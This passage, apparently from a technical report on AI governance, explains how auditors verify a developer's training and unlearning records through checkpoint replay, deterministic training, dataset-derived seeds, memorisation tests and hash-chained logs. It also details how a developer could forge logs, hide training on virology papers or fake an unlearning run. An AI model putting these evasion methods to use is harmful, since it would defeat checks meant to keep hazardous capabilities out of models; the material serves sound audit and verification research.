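They built one for a network with 8 hidden units and mini-batches of 32 digit images, each with 784 pixels. Here the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. With 31 hidden units, the right side would be 25,296, which is larger than the left, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

Even when the guarantee applies, the forged images may be useless. The proof lets a pixel take any value, but a real image file allows only 256 levels of brightness, so a verifier who finds a pixel with negative brightness knows the image is invalid. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find an exact forgery made of valid images, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. An efficient method would make their reassurance about existing attacks much less useful.

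Text is restricted too, because it must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the invented developer's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, about 65 million bits are enough to specify all 4,194,304 tokens in a mini-batch. The resulting gradient has 7 billion numbers, or 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. There are far more possible gradients than possible mini-batches, so counting alone doesn't prove that two different mini-batches must produce the same gradient. Some may do so anyway, but a developer would have to find them.

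### How rare forging data is

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. For a chosen example, they define the forging set as all data points whose gradients are within ε of that example's gradient, and they calculate an upper bound on the set's volume.

Their simplest case is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d input numbers to a known answer. They consider inputs within a distance R of the origin and answers between −R and R. As long as the original example has a gradient other than zero, the forging set fills at most this share of the space:

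[d / (d − 1)] × ε / R²

With 100 input numbers, R = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the share is at most about one in 100 million. Dixit and colleagues prove a similar limit for a network with one hidden layer.

For more general models, the limit is a constant times ε^((d − r)/2). The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly as the data changes, and that it changes at some minimum rate in all but at most r of the d directions. Without the second assumption, the gradient could stay constant over a whole region of data, and any point in that region would be a perfect forgery. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller makes the limit 10 billion times smaller.

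Dixit and colleagues infer that a developer who samples ordinary data is very unlikely to come across a forgery, and that one who constructs a forgery deliberately will need unusual data. An auditor could therefore look for mini-batches that do not resemble the rest of the dataset. This might expose an exact forgery, which would pass the comparison with the checkpoints. It would miss the forgeries of Thudi and colleagues, which consist of ordinary images from the dataset, but their errors are too large to pass that comparison.

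The limit is less reassuring for a large language model. For a fixed ε, it grows without bound as the number of data dimensions increases, so it is informative only if ε also shrinks. It also treats data as points in a continuous space, but passages of text are separate points with no volume, so an auditor cannot infer from a small volume how many passages would work.

Mini-batches weaken it further. If a developer replaces one passage out of 2,048, the new passage's gradient can differ from the old one's by 2,048 times ε, because averaging divides the difference by 2,048. Dixit and colleagues note that when a mini-batch is large enough, any replacement will pass. In both their theory and the experiments with bfloat16, the weak point is a single example in a large mini-batch.

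### One document or a whole topic

The hypothetical developer's chances depend heavily on how much it has to hide. Suppose a hospital wants one case report removed, and the report was in a single mini-batch. The developer could try 1,000 alternative mini-batches with about as much computing as 1,000 training steps, less than 1 per cent of the original run. In bfloat16, the best of them might well pass, because only one passage in 2,048 has to be replaced.

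Suppose the developer never filtered its data but wants to claim that it did. If about 8 per cent of the passages came from documents that the filter should have removed, an average mini-batch contains around 170 of them, so the developer would have to forge practically every one of the 131,130 steps. At 1,000 attempts per step, the search would use as much computing as 1,000 full training runs, and the errors would probably be larger because more of each mini-batch has to change. Filtering the data and training again would take far less computing. A better search method could narrow this gap, and the attack that substitutes close neighbours already avoids testing so many random mini-batches. But the known attacks look far more dangerous for a claim about one person's data than for a claim about a whole subject.

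### The same weights have the same knowledge

Thudi and colleagues' argument is about the influence of data, such as the hospital's case report. Two developers could have identical weights even though only one of them trained on the report. The hospital could check whether the model predicts the report suspiciously well, which would be some evidence that the developer used it. Suliman and colleagues point out that the developer could try to rebut this evidence with a forged log.

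A claim about hazardous capability, by contrast, depends on what someone can get out of the weights. In the toy case, the model predicts 0.3 whether it learned from {2, 4} or {1, 5}. Likewise, two language models with identical weights give the same answers to the same prompts and respond in the same way to the same fine-tuning, even if they were trained on different datasets. If one contains knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, so does the other. When Thudi and colleagues write that the weights have no universally verifiable property of being unlearned, they mean a property that depends on the history of the data. Their result gives no reason to think that testing a model for hazardous knowledge is pointless. The tests can still miss knowledge for the reasons in the previous section, which are unrelated to forging.

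Forging gives an auditor a reason to test the model even when the training record is true. Suppose the invented developer first trains in private on virology papers and finds harmless mini-batches that reproduce every update. It then trains again on the harmless mini-batches while an auditor watches. The second run uses no virology papers, but the developer chose its mini-batches to match updates made with those papers, and it produces the same final weights as the private run. Thudi and colleagues point out that a proof of which data a computation used would not prevent this. They suggest restricting where training data may come from, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic defences against the known approximate attacks. Forging would also be much harder if the auditor fixed the order of the data in advance.

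Nobody has carried out such a run with a language model. The matches would have to be extremely close, because each of the 131,130 steps starts from the result of the last, so small errors build up. Errors do not build up this way in an ordinary forged log, because the verifier starts each check from a saved checkpoint. If the trick worked, the developer's training record would be accurate and complete yet list only harmless documents. The auditor would have to question the model to find out what knowledge it contained.

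## How does an auditor replay a training log?

An auditor replays a training log by re-running segments of the training and comparing the results with the saved checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* for disputes over stolen models and for companies that train models on computers they don't control.

### What the developer saves and the auditor re-runs

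The developer has to prepare for a replay while training the model. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it also records which training examples were in the mini-batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and publishes it. The developer can keep the examples private until the auditor asks for some of them, because examples made up afterwards would not match the published hashes.

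The auditor first checks where training started. Random starting weights follow a known distribution, so a statistical test can show whether the first checkpoint fits it. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the weights of an image classifier called ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps on average, and those of the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. Choi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can still choose convenient weights that look random. If training started from an existing model, the auditor also needs that model's training record. This applies to the invented developer, whose 300 unlearning steps started from a pretrained model.

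The auditor then picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, checks the mini-batches against their hashes and runs the k steps. The segment passes if the resulting weights are close enough to the next saved checkpoint.

Auditors replay the log segment by segment, partly to save computing power and partly because small differences build up over a long replay. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that re-ran every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 for 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same mini-batches in the same order. The second model ended up 95.5 per cent as far from the first as a model trained from different starting weights. When they compared the weights after every step, the error was about 0.1 per cent of the distance between models with different starting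 weights.

### Measuring the error

A distance between two sets of weights means little without a scale. Choi and colleagues divide it by how far the weights moved during the segment. If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start, W the next checkpoint in the log and Ŵ the result of the replay, the reproduction error is

‖Ŵ − W‖ / [ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) / 2 ]

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, calculated over all the weights. In the toy model from the previous section, the single weight starts at 0 and moves to 0.3 after a step on {2, 4}. Suppose the log lists {2, 4} but the developer used {2, 6}, so the saved weight is 0.4. The replay gives 0.3, and the error is 0.1 divided by 0.35, or about 0.29. The error ranges from 0 for an exact replay to 2 when the two runs move in opposite directions. Jia and colleagues instead divide by the distance between two unrelated models, so their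 percentages are not comparable with this measure.

The auditor rejects a segment if its error is above a threshold, ε. As with forged logs, a low ε produces false alarms and a high ε lets altered segments through. Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if an honest replay stays below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where δ is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept. δ must be very low when the auditor replays many segments. If δ is 1 per cent and the errors are independent, an honest developer has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one of 100 replays. If δ is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 1 per cent.

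To find a suitable ε, an auditor can replay the same segment several times and see how much the results vary. Choi and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They then secretly added 5 per cent of extra data (computer code) to one 1,000-step segment. The difference between the recorded and replayed weights was clearly larger than the differences between replays of the same data. They do not expect the method to catch much smaller additions, such as a single copyrighted work.

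### Why two honest runs differ

One reason is that the rounding described in the previous section depends on the order of the additions, which differs between types of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that a GPU splits each large calculation among thousands of parallel threads. GPU types differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they split the same calculation differently and finish the parts in a different order.

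*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other differences that don't depend on order. Some processors calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each manufacturer's random number generator also produces a different sequence from the same seed.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a calculation give the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from reproducibility, which means getting the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Deterministic mode does not provide reproducibility. In Jia and colleagues' early experiments, it cut the error of a full ResNet-20 replay from 95.5 to 56.9 per cent but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and it brought no similar reduction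 in error for ResNet-50.

Exact replay on any hardware would remove the need for a tolerance, which leaves room for small alterations.

### Exact replay across GPU types

Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact replay for two small models. In their method, the developer computes each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and rounds it to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding removes the difference. This fails when the true value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because the GPUs can round in opposite directions, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a value is close to halfway, and the auditor copies that choice if its own value is also close to halfway.

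The experiments involved training ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch on small photographs and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on Shakespeare. On three types of Nvidia GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), every pairing of developer and auditor ended with identical weights. The auditor corrected only 20 to 25 values per step on average. With this prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

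The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with the 2.78 gigabytes needed to save the model's weights at every step, and say the log is more than 140 times smaller. Most of this storage advantage disappears if the developer saves checkpoints less often. At the invented developer's interval of 131 steps, the rounding logs for one GPT-2 segment would take up about 2.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as one checkpoint.

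A dishonest developer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could also choose the rounding directions to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues think too few values are involved for the developer to plant a particular behaviour in the model this way, but they leave a full answer to later work. They also don't cover distributed training, in which many GPUs share each step, though every large language model needs it.

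### Deterministic training of larger models

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn extended exact replay to distributed training. The company is building a network that trains models on many people's computers, so it has a commercial interest in checking work done on machines it cannot trust. The team trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

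The developers' software performs every sum in a fixed order, including the sums that combine results from different GPUs. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same on any hardware. The order of the training text also depends only on the seed and the dataset, however many GPUs share the work. As a result, one computer can replay a step that 48 GPUs ran together and get exactly the same weights. The developers published a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

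Open-1B trained about five times more slowly than it would have with ordinary software on the same six machines, not counting the hashing, which added six seconds to each step. The developers limited the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation, but this made the finished model slightly worse at predicting text, by about 0.2 nats compared with a model they trained in the ordinary way. A fivefold slowdown would stretch the invented developer's five-day run to nearly four weeks.

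Replaying all of Open-1B's training on one machine is impractical. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for the whole run. They propose that many volunteers each replay a few steps. A guarantee for the whole run then depends on the volunteers together covering every step, and on Gensyn's proprietary library, which fixes the order of the sums.

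Determinism on a single type of hardware adds much less computing time. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that the main slowdown comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Computing attention's gradients in a fixed order reduced the speed of that calculation by up to 37.9 per cent. They made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work so that fewer processors sit idle. They expect little slowdown from the other operations in a typical training run.

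Some large developers already train this way for their own reasons, such as tracing faults. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic software for pretraining, later training and use of the finished model. By the company's own assessment, the software has "minimal performance overhead". This suggests that exact replay of a large commercial model may be affordable on the developer's type of hardware, though probably not yet on any other.

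An auditor without that hardware could ask the developer to do the replay. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments, and the auditor and developer repeat the process until the remaining segment is short enough for the auditor to check independently.

### Sampling the pretraining run

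The invented developer's pretraining took five days on 128 processors, or about 15,400 processor-hours. Replaying each of the 1,000 segments takes about 15 processor-hours if the auditor's machines are as fast. An auditor who has enough computing time to replay only 100 segments must choose which ones.

Jia and colleagues choose the segments with the largest weight changes because, they argue, changes in honest training tend to be small and a forger's errors are easiest to see in large ones. But a developer who knows this rule can keep the changes in altered segments small. Choi and colleagues mention that the developer might do this by training for a while at a lower learning rate than the one recorded in the log. Choosing segments at random avoids this weakness, provided the auditor chooses only after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints.

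Suppose the developer altered 10 of the 1,000 segments. The auditor misses all of them only if every one is among the 900 segments that nobody replays. The probability of that is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

so the auditor has a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance is 10 per cent. The table gives the chances for other numbers, assuming that an altered segment always fails its replay.

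| Segments replayed | Processor-hours | 1 altered | 10 altered | 50 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 260 | 4,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 500 | 7,700 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is thus good at catching widespread cheating, such as a developer never filtering the data, but poor at catching cheating confined to one segment. Each segment covers 550 million tokens, enough for 55,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each. A developer who wanted to hide training on such papers would therefore have good reason to put them all in one segment. However, an auditor can run tests that need less compute than a replay on every segment, and these may show which ones look suspicious.

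A 10 per cent chance of detection may still deter some developers. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it is very likely to escape detection, and how likely that must be presumably depends on the penalty.

### Storing the checkpoints

The 14 terabytes calculated earlier for the 1,000 checkpoints cover only the 16-bit weights. That would be enough if each step depended only on the current gradient, but most developers of language models use an update rule called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. Both affect the size of the next step, so an auditor who loads the weights without these averages will take different steps from the developer, even with the right data.

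If the developer stores both averages as 32-bit numbers, they add eight bytes per weight. Many training programs also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, which adds four. With the two bytes for the 16-bit weight itself, the total is 14 bytes per weight, or 98 gigabytes per checkpoint and 98 terabytes for the whole run. Open-1B does not use the 32-bit copy. Without it, the hypothetical run would need 10 bytes per weight, or 70 terabytes in total.

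The training text is small by comparison. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token fits in two bytes, so all 550 billion take up about 1.1 terabytes.

Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce the storage but lengthen the segments. With 100 checkpoints, the total falls to about 10 terabytes, but each replay takes ten times as long and more honest errors can build up. Exact replay prevents this buildup, so the developer can publish a hash for every step and keep full checkpoints only at long intervals, as with Open-1B.

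The log also has to record everything unusual that happened during training. The Open-1B run stopped and restarted several times, and its software skipped ten updates because two mini-batches had produced unusually large gradients. An auditor who didn't know about the skipped updates would end up with different weights than the developer, even if the developer was honest.

### Replaying an unlearning run in full

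The developer's 300 unlearning steps are few enough for the auditor to replay them all. If each step takes as much compute as a pretraining step, the full replay takes about 35 processor-hours, a little more than two pretraining segments. Because the auditor replays every step instead of a sample, no altered step can be skipped by chance.

A full replay would expose the engineers who stopped after 30 steps, because it would continue for 300 steps while the released weights come from step 30. If every step moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the replay would move them ten times as far as the real run did, and the reproduction error would be about 1.6. Real steps vary in size and direction, but the error should still be far above that of an honestly logged run.

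Unintentional errors can also build up over 300 steps, so intermediate checkpoints help. Saving one every 50 steps, plus the starting point, would take about 700 gigabytes. The log must also include the method's random choices, such as the directions RMU uses, because an auditor who picks different ones will end up with different weights.

With exact replay, the auditor can also show a third party where a false log goes wrong. Srivastava and colleagues do this with a method from blockchain research. The developer and the auditor each compute a hash of the weights after every step, then compare their hashes from halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later; if not, it comes at that point or earlier. The developer and auditor keep halving the remaining stretch this way, and need at most nine comparisons to find the first disputed step out of 300. The third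 party then has to re-run only that step.

A full replay of the unlearning run does not show how the developer made the starting checkpoint. The auditor has only the sampled pretraining record as evidence of that. If the knowledge-removal claim depends on both the filter and the unlearning run, the auditor has much stronger evidence for the unlearning run than for the filter.

### Data that the run itself produces

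Many developers also train their models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The run therefore generates its training data as it goes.

Choi and colleagues exclude training from their protocol when some of the data does not exist at the start of the run. To make forging harder, they derive the order of the mini-batches from a hash of the whole dataset, which a developer cannot compute until all the data exists. The same problem arises when a model writes or rewrites its own training text during the run.

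The developer can save the text that the model wrote and let the auditor replay the updates from it. The replay shows which text changed the weights, and the auditor can search that text for virology. But the replay does not show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest developer could use the current weights at each step to forge harmless text.

To rule this out, the auditor would have to generate the text again. Reproducing it exactly is difficult because a model usually answers many prompts at once, and the number of prompts affects how the GPU splits its calculations. This can change the results slightly, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. Developers also tend to use one program to generate text and another to train the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large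 gap between the probabilities the two programs calculate for the same text.

Engineers have made quick progress on both problems. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first software to make a model's answers independent of the other prompts slowed token generation by about 61.5 per cent. A later version reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent, and its developers then used it for fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Detent* (2026) lists four systems in which the generating and training programs agree bit for bit.

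An auditor may not be able to reproduce text or scores that came from outside the model. Web search results may have changed since training, and people who rated the model's answers may not give the same ratings again. The auditor can replay the updates using the saved search results and ratings, but needs other evidence that those records are genuine.

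## How can an auditor tell that documented steps took place?

An auditor who replays 100 of the hypothetical developer's 1,000 segments has not checked the other 900. The checkpoints for those segments could come from a different training run, or the developer could have made them up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that the original proof-of-learning scheme could accept false records. It concluded that proving such a scheme secure would require a better understanding of training noise and of how optimisation works in deep networks.

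Two years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, found that newer schemes still relied on intuition and experiment. Under the formal criterion they proposed, an auditor should be able to work backwards from an honest record to data that resemble the real training data, but not from a forged one. Their analysis covers thieves who never trained the model, but not developers who misdescribe a genuine training run.

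### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues address the developer's case, which they call the Proof-of-Training-Data problem. By their definition, a solution must lead the auditor to accept a true record with high probability. It must also lead the auditor to reject, with high probability, a record that names a dataset other than the one the developer used, even if the developer used as much computing as is feasible to fake it.

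This is stricter than proof-of-learning, which only has to stop people who use less computing than the original training took. Someone who steals a model has no reason to use more, but a developer hiding its use of virology papers might. A scheme that meets the stricter standard also solves the proof-of-learning problem, because the size of the dataset shows how much computing the training needed.

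To meet the definition, a scheme must satisfy two conditions. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that leads to the same final weights through honest training. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the listed data could not have produced. Without rules about where training starts, a developer can break uniqueness simply by naming the finished weights as the starting weights and listing no steps. Data forging can also break uniqueness, in a subtler way.

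Choi and colleagues list known attacks, add some of their own and show that their checks detect them, but they do not prove that their scheme meets these conditions.

### A seed calculated from the dataset

Training software calculates the random starting weights and the order of the data from a number called the seed. Developers normally pick this number freely. To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues make them calculate it from the data instead:

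s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, H is a public hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. An auditor who has only the hashes of the items can recalculate s, then check that the first checkpoint and the data order are the ones s produces.

Changing one letter of one document gives a completely different seed, so the developer could not hide a hospital's case report by swapping one passage in a mini-batch of 2,048. The altered dataset would require different starting weights and a different order for all 270 million passages, and the saved checkpoints would match neither. The developer also can't prepare a forged mini-batch in advance, because that requires knowing the weights at that step, which depend on the whole dataset, including the forgery.

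The developer can still try different values of r, about 4.3 billion in all, but it has to train a model to find the final weights each one produces. This protects uniqueness only if different starting weights lead to different final weights. They don't in the one-weight toy model, because training pulls the weight towards the average of the numbers from any starting point. Choi and colleagues argue informally that they do in large networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so even a layer of 8 units has 40,320 equivalent versions. These versions usually have very different weights, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions this argument requires.

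The developer must adopt the rule before training. If the invented developer chose its seed in the ordinary way, an auditor cannot apply this check to its run.

### The memorisation test

For faithfulness, the auditor needs a test cheap enough to run on every segment. Choi and colleagues found one in a side effect of training. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They define the memorisation of a passage d at a checkpoint W as

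M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The held-out text comes from the end of the seed's data order, and the developer leaves it out of training. Because the seed selects it, the developer cannot choose text that suits its story. The jump in memorisation over segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.05 to 3.00 during a segment, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.15 to 2.90. The passage's memorisation rises by 0.20, from −0.10 to 0.10. The remaining 0.05 of the drop in the passage's loss is general progress that the held-out text shares.

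The result from a single passage is noisy, so the auditor tests many. It finds the median jump for passages drawn from the whole training run. A passage from some other segment has an even chance of a jump above this median. If 70 out of 100 passages from the listed segment have jumps above it, the probability of getting at least that many by luck is about 1 in 25,000. The auditor can also pool the results from all the checkpoints, and then needs only a few passages from each.

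Calculating the loss on a passage takes about a third as much computing as training on it. The auditor calculates four sets of losses, each covering 1 per cent of the data, which takes 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3 per cent, of the computing used for training. This is about 200 processor-hours for the invented developer's run. The same amount of computing would replay only 13 of the 1,000 segments, while the memorisation test covers them all.

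### Joined runs, interpolated checkpoints and skipped data

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because EleutherAI, which made them, had published the exact order of their training data. In the honest GPT-2 record, average memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint after the model trained on it.

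They then produced false records. The first joined nine checkpoints from one training run to later checkpoints from another. A developer could do this to hide whatever data the second run used before the join. A plot of the distance between successive checkpoints revealed the join, because the weights moved much further there than in neighbouring segments. Memorisation of the data listed before the join also stopped abruptly, whereas in a genuine record it fades gradually.

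A developer could hide the large movement by breaking it into small ones. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then interpolated the rest by choosing points on the straight line between two sets of weights. With well-chosen points, the loss on held-out text looked just like that of a real run. But memorisation did not peak where it should have, and a 1 per cent sample of the data was enough to show this. The test also exposed interpolated checkpoints in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. A developer could create the missing peaks by briefly training each interpolated checkpoint on its listed data, but this would move the weights further and might show on the distance plot.

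In the third kind of false record, the developer lists data that it skipped. The skipped passages then behave like held-out text, and the auditor can use this to estimate how many there are. It finds the jump that, say, 10 per cent of held-out passages fall below, and counts how many of the listed passages fall below the same mark. If the developer trained on all of them, very few should. If it skipped half, at least 5 per cent should. The auditor then calculates

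λ = share of listed passages below the mark / share of held-out passages below the mark

λ should be at least as large as the fraction that the developer skipped. Choi and colleagues skipped none, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data in a segment of the GPT-2 run. λ consistently separated the honest segments from the others, even at 5 per cent. It worked well for the two larger Pythia models too, but gave only a loose limit for the smallest. Because λ is an upper limit, a high value does not prove that the developer skipped anything. It tells the auditor which segment to replay.

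The full protocol runs these checks on every segment and replays the suspicious ones and a few random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some violations could still go undetected. The memorisation test cannot reveal undeclared data, because the auditor has no passages to test. Small changes, such as a few added documents or slight edits made directly to the weights, can escape the whole protocol. Combining several attacks might defeat checks that catch each one alone. Memorisation also weakens late in training, when the learning rate is low. In the smallest Pythia model, the jumps for new and held-out text overlapped almost completely by the end, though the effect was still clear in the largest.

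### Evidence from larger models

Choi and colleagues published this as an initial proposal in 2023. Their largest model had one-seventh as many weights as the hypothetical developer's model. Later researchers have tested two of the proposal's main components, memorisation and sampled replay, on larger models.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test for whether one company built its model from another's. They measured how well a model predicts passages from a known training run and checked whether it does better on passages from later in the run. To allow for passages that are easy for any model, they compared its predictions with those of an independent model. If the developer shuffled its training data and the tested model has no connection with the run, any correlation between the predictions and the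 order of the passages is due to chance, and the researchers can calculate the probability of one at least as strong as they observed.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. One 7-billion-weight OLMo model still carried a detectable trace of the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. The invented developer's 300 unlearning steps would therefore probably leave the trace of its pretraining data in place, although the researchers did not test unlearning.

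They also found what appears to be a false record for a real model. EleutherAI trained some Pythia models on a full dataset and others on a version without duplicate documents. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version without duplicates, but the order test indicated the full dataset, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ that this was chance. Researchers commonly use this model to study training. The error was probably an innocent mix-up, but a developer who accidentally trained on its unfiltered text would be making the same kind of error.

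Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, returned to replay but did it during training. A program beside the training software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with hashes of the data and the optimiser's running averages. It immediately replays about 1 per cent of the steps. A hash of each step's data and result determines whether the program replays it, so a developer cannot find out in time to fake only the steps that won't be checked. If a replay always exposes a false step, a developer who fakes 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected, and one who fakes 300 has a 5 per cent chance.

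They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, it added at most 19 per cent to training time. In their comparison, it detected added, substituted and skipped data more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues. The difference was clearest for added data, where the memorisation test could not work. The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's computer. The fast version is secure only if the developer cannot copy or alter the program's hidden code.

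### A filtered dataset that the developer did not use

Suppose the invented developer trained on unfiltered text and wants a record that shows filtered text. The easiest way is to delete from the real log the 8 per cent of documents that the filter should have removed. The memorisation test would probably miss this, because the developer did train on every remaining document in the segment where the log lists it. Checking the seed would reveal the deletion, because the hash of the filtered dataset produces a different order from the one in the log. Replay would reveal it too. An average mini-batch would be missing about 8 per cent of its passages, so replaying almost any segment should produce an error far above the honest level.

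The developer might instead make up a log with the filtered documents in the order that the seed requires. The seed check would then pass, but the memorisation test would fail throughout the run because the documents would be in the wrong segments.

A developer that plans the deception before training can pass both tests. It calculates the seed from the filtered dataset and trains in the correct order, but also trains on the rejected virology papers between the documented steps. Every documented step still takes place, so the auditor has to look for undeclared data instead.

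*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open problem how to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset. The checks here help only indirectly, by tying the run to one list of documents that the auditor can then search for virology. Liu and Sharma's program allows this search without giving the auditor the documents. It stores a hash of every stretch of text of a set length, so an auditor who has a hazardous paper can look for its hashes in the record. This search would find an exact copy but miss a paraphrase.

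### An unlearning run that exists only in the log

Choi and colleagues mention developers who falsely claim to have trained on safety data, which resembles faking an unlearning run. But the researchers did not test their checks on unlearning, and an auditor would have to adapt them.

If the developer did no unlearning and released the pretrained weights, an auditor can detect this by comparing the hashes of the first and last checkpoints. The engineers who stopped after 30 of the 300 steps are harder to catch, because their weights did change. If the log requires a checkpoint every 50 steps, they have to invent most of them. If they repeat the weights from step 30, the distance between those checkpoints will be zero. If they interpolate between the starting weights and those from step 30, the checkpoints will lie on a straight line, which is very unlikely in a real run with changing mini-batches.

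The memorisation test is less straightforward. If the developer used the sign-reversing method, the loss on the forget set should rise instead of fall. But it would probably rise on virology text in general, so the auditor would find it hard to tell which passages the developer had used in which segment. If the run also included ordinary training on harmless text, the auditor could look for the usual jumps on that text. RMU trains on the model's activations instead of its predictions, so the auditor would do better to measure whether the activations on hazardous text move towards the logged random directions from one checkpoint to the next.

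The seed is easier to adapt. When data arrive in stages, Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate a new seed for each dataset and continue training from the current weights. The invented developer could calculate a seed from its forget set and harmless text before the first unlearning step. An auditor could also require the developer to generate RMU's random directions from this seed, so that it couldn't choose them afterwards to fit a made-up log.

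Even so, replaying all 300 steps is the better check, and the adapted tests are useful mainly when the auditor cannot get suitable hardware.

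## What do signed logs, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware add?

An auditor needs the developer's data, its checkpoints and suitable hardware to replay even 300 unlearning steps. The developer may refuse to share the data or checkpoints, and the auditor may lack the hardware. Signed logs, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs allow an auditor to check parts of a training record without replaying it. They differ widely in what they establish and the resources they require.

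### Hash-chained logs

A commitment fixes the content of one file. A hash chain does the same for a log that grows over time, because each new hash depends on all the entries before it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, built such a log for fine-tuning and unlearning. After update t, the developer's software hashes the change in the weights, Δₜ. It then combines this hash with a description of the update, μₜ, the time, τₜ, and the previous hash in the chain:

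hₜ = H( hₜ₋₁ ∘ H( μₜ ∘ H(Δₜ) ∘ τₜ ) )

Suppose the invented developer logs its 300 steps in this way and later rewrites the description of step 30. This changes h₃₀ and every later hash up to h₃₀₀. The developer can recalculate all 271 hashes almost instantly, so the altered log will look consistent to an auditor who has no earlier hash to compare it with. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold the latest hash. An auditor who received h₃₀₀ before the change can recalculate the chain and see that it now ends in a different value.

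On a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, keeping such a log took 3.4 milliseconds per step and slowed the run by only 5.7 per cent. The software had little to hash because the run used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Hashing a whole model takes longer, as in the Open-1B run.

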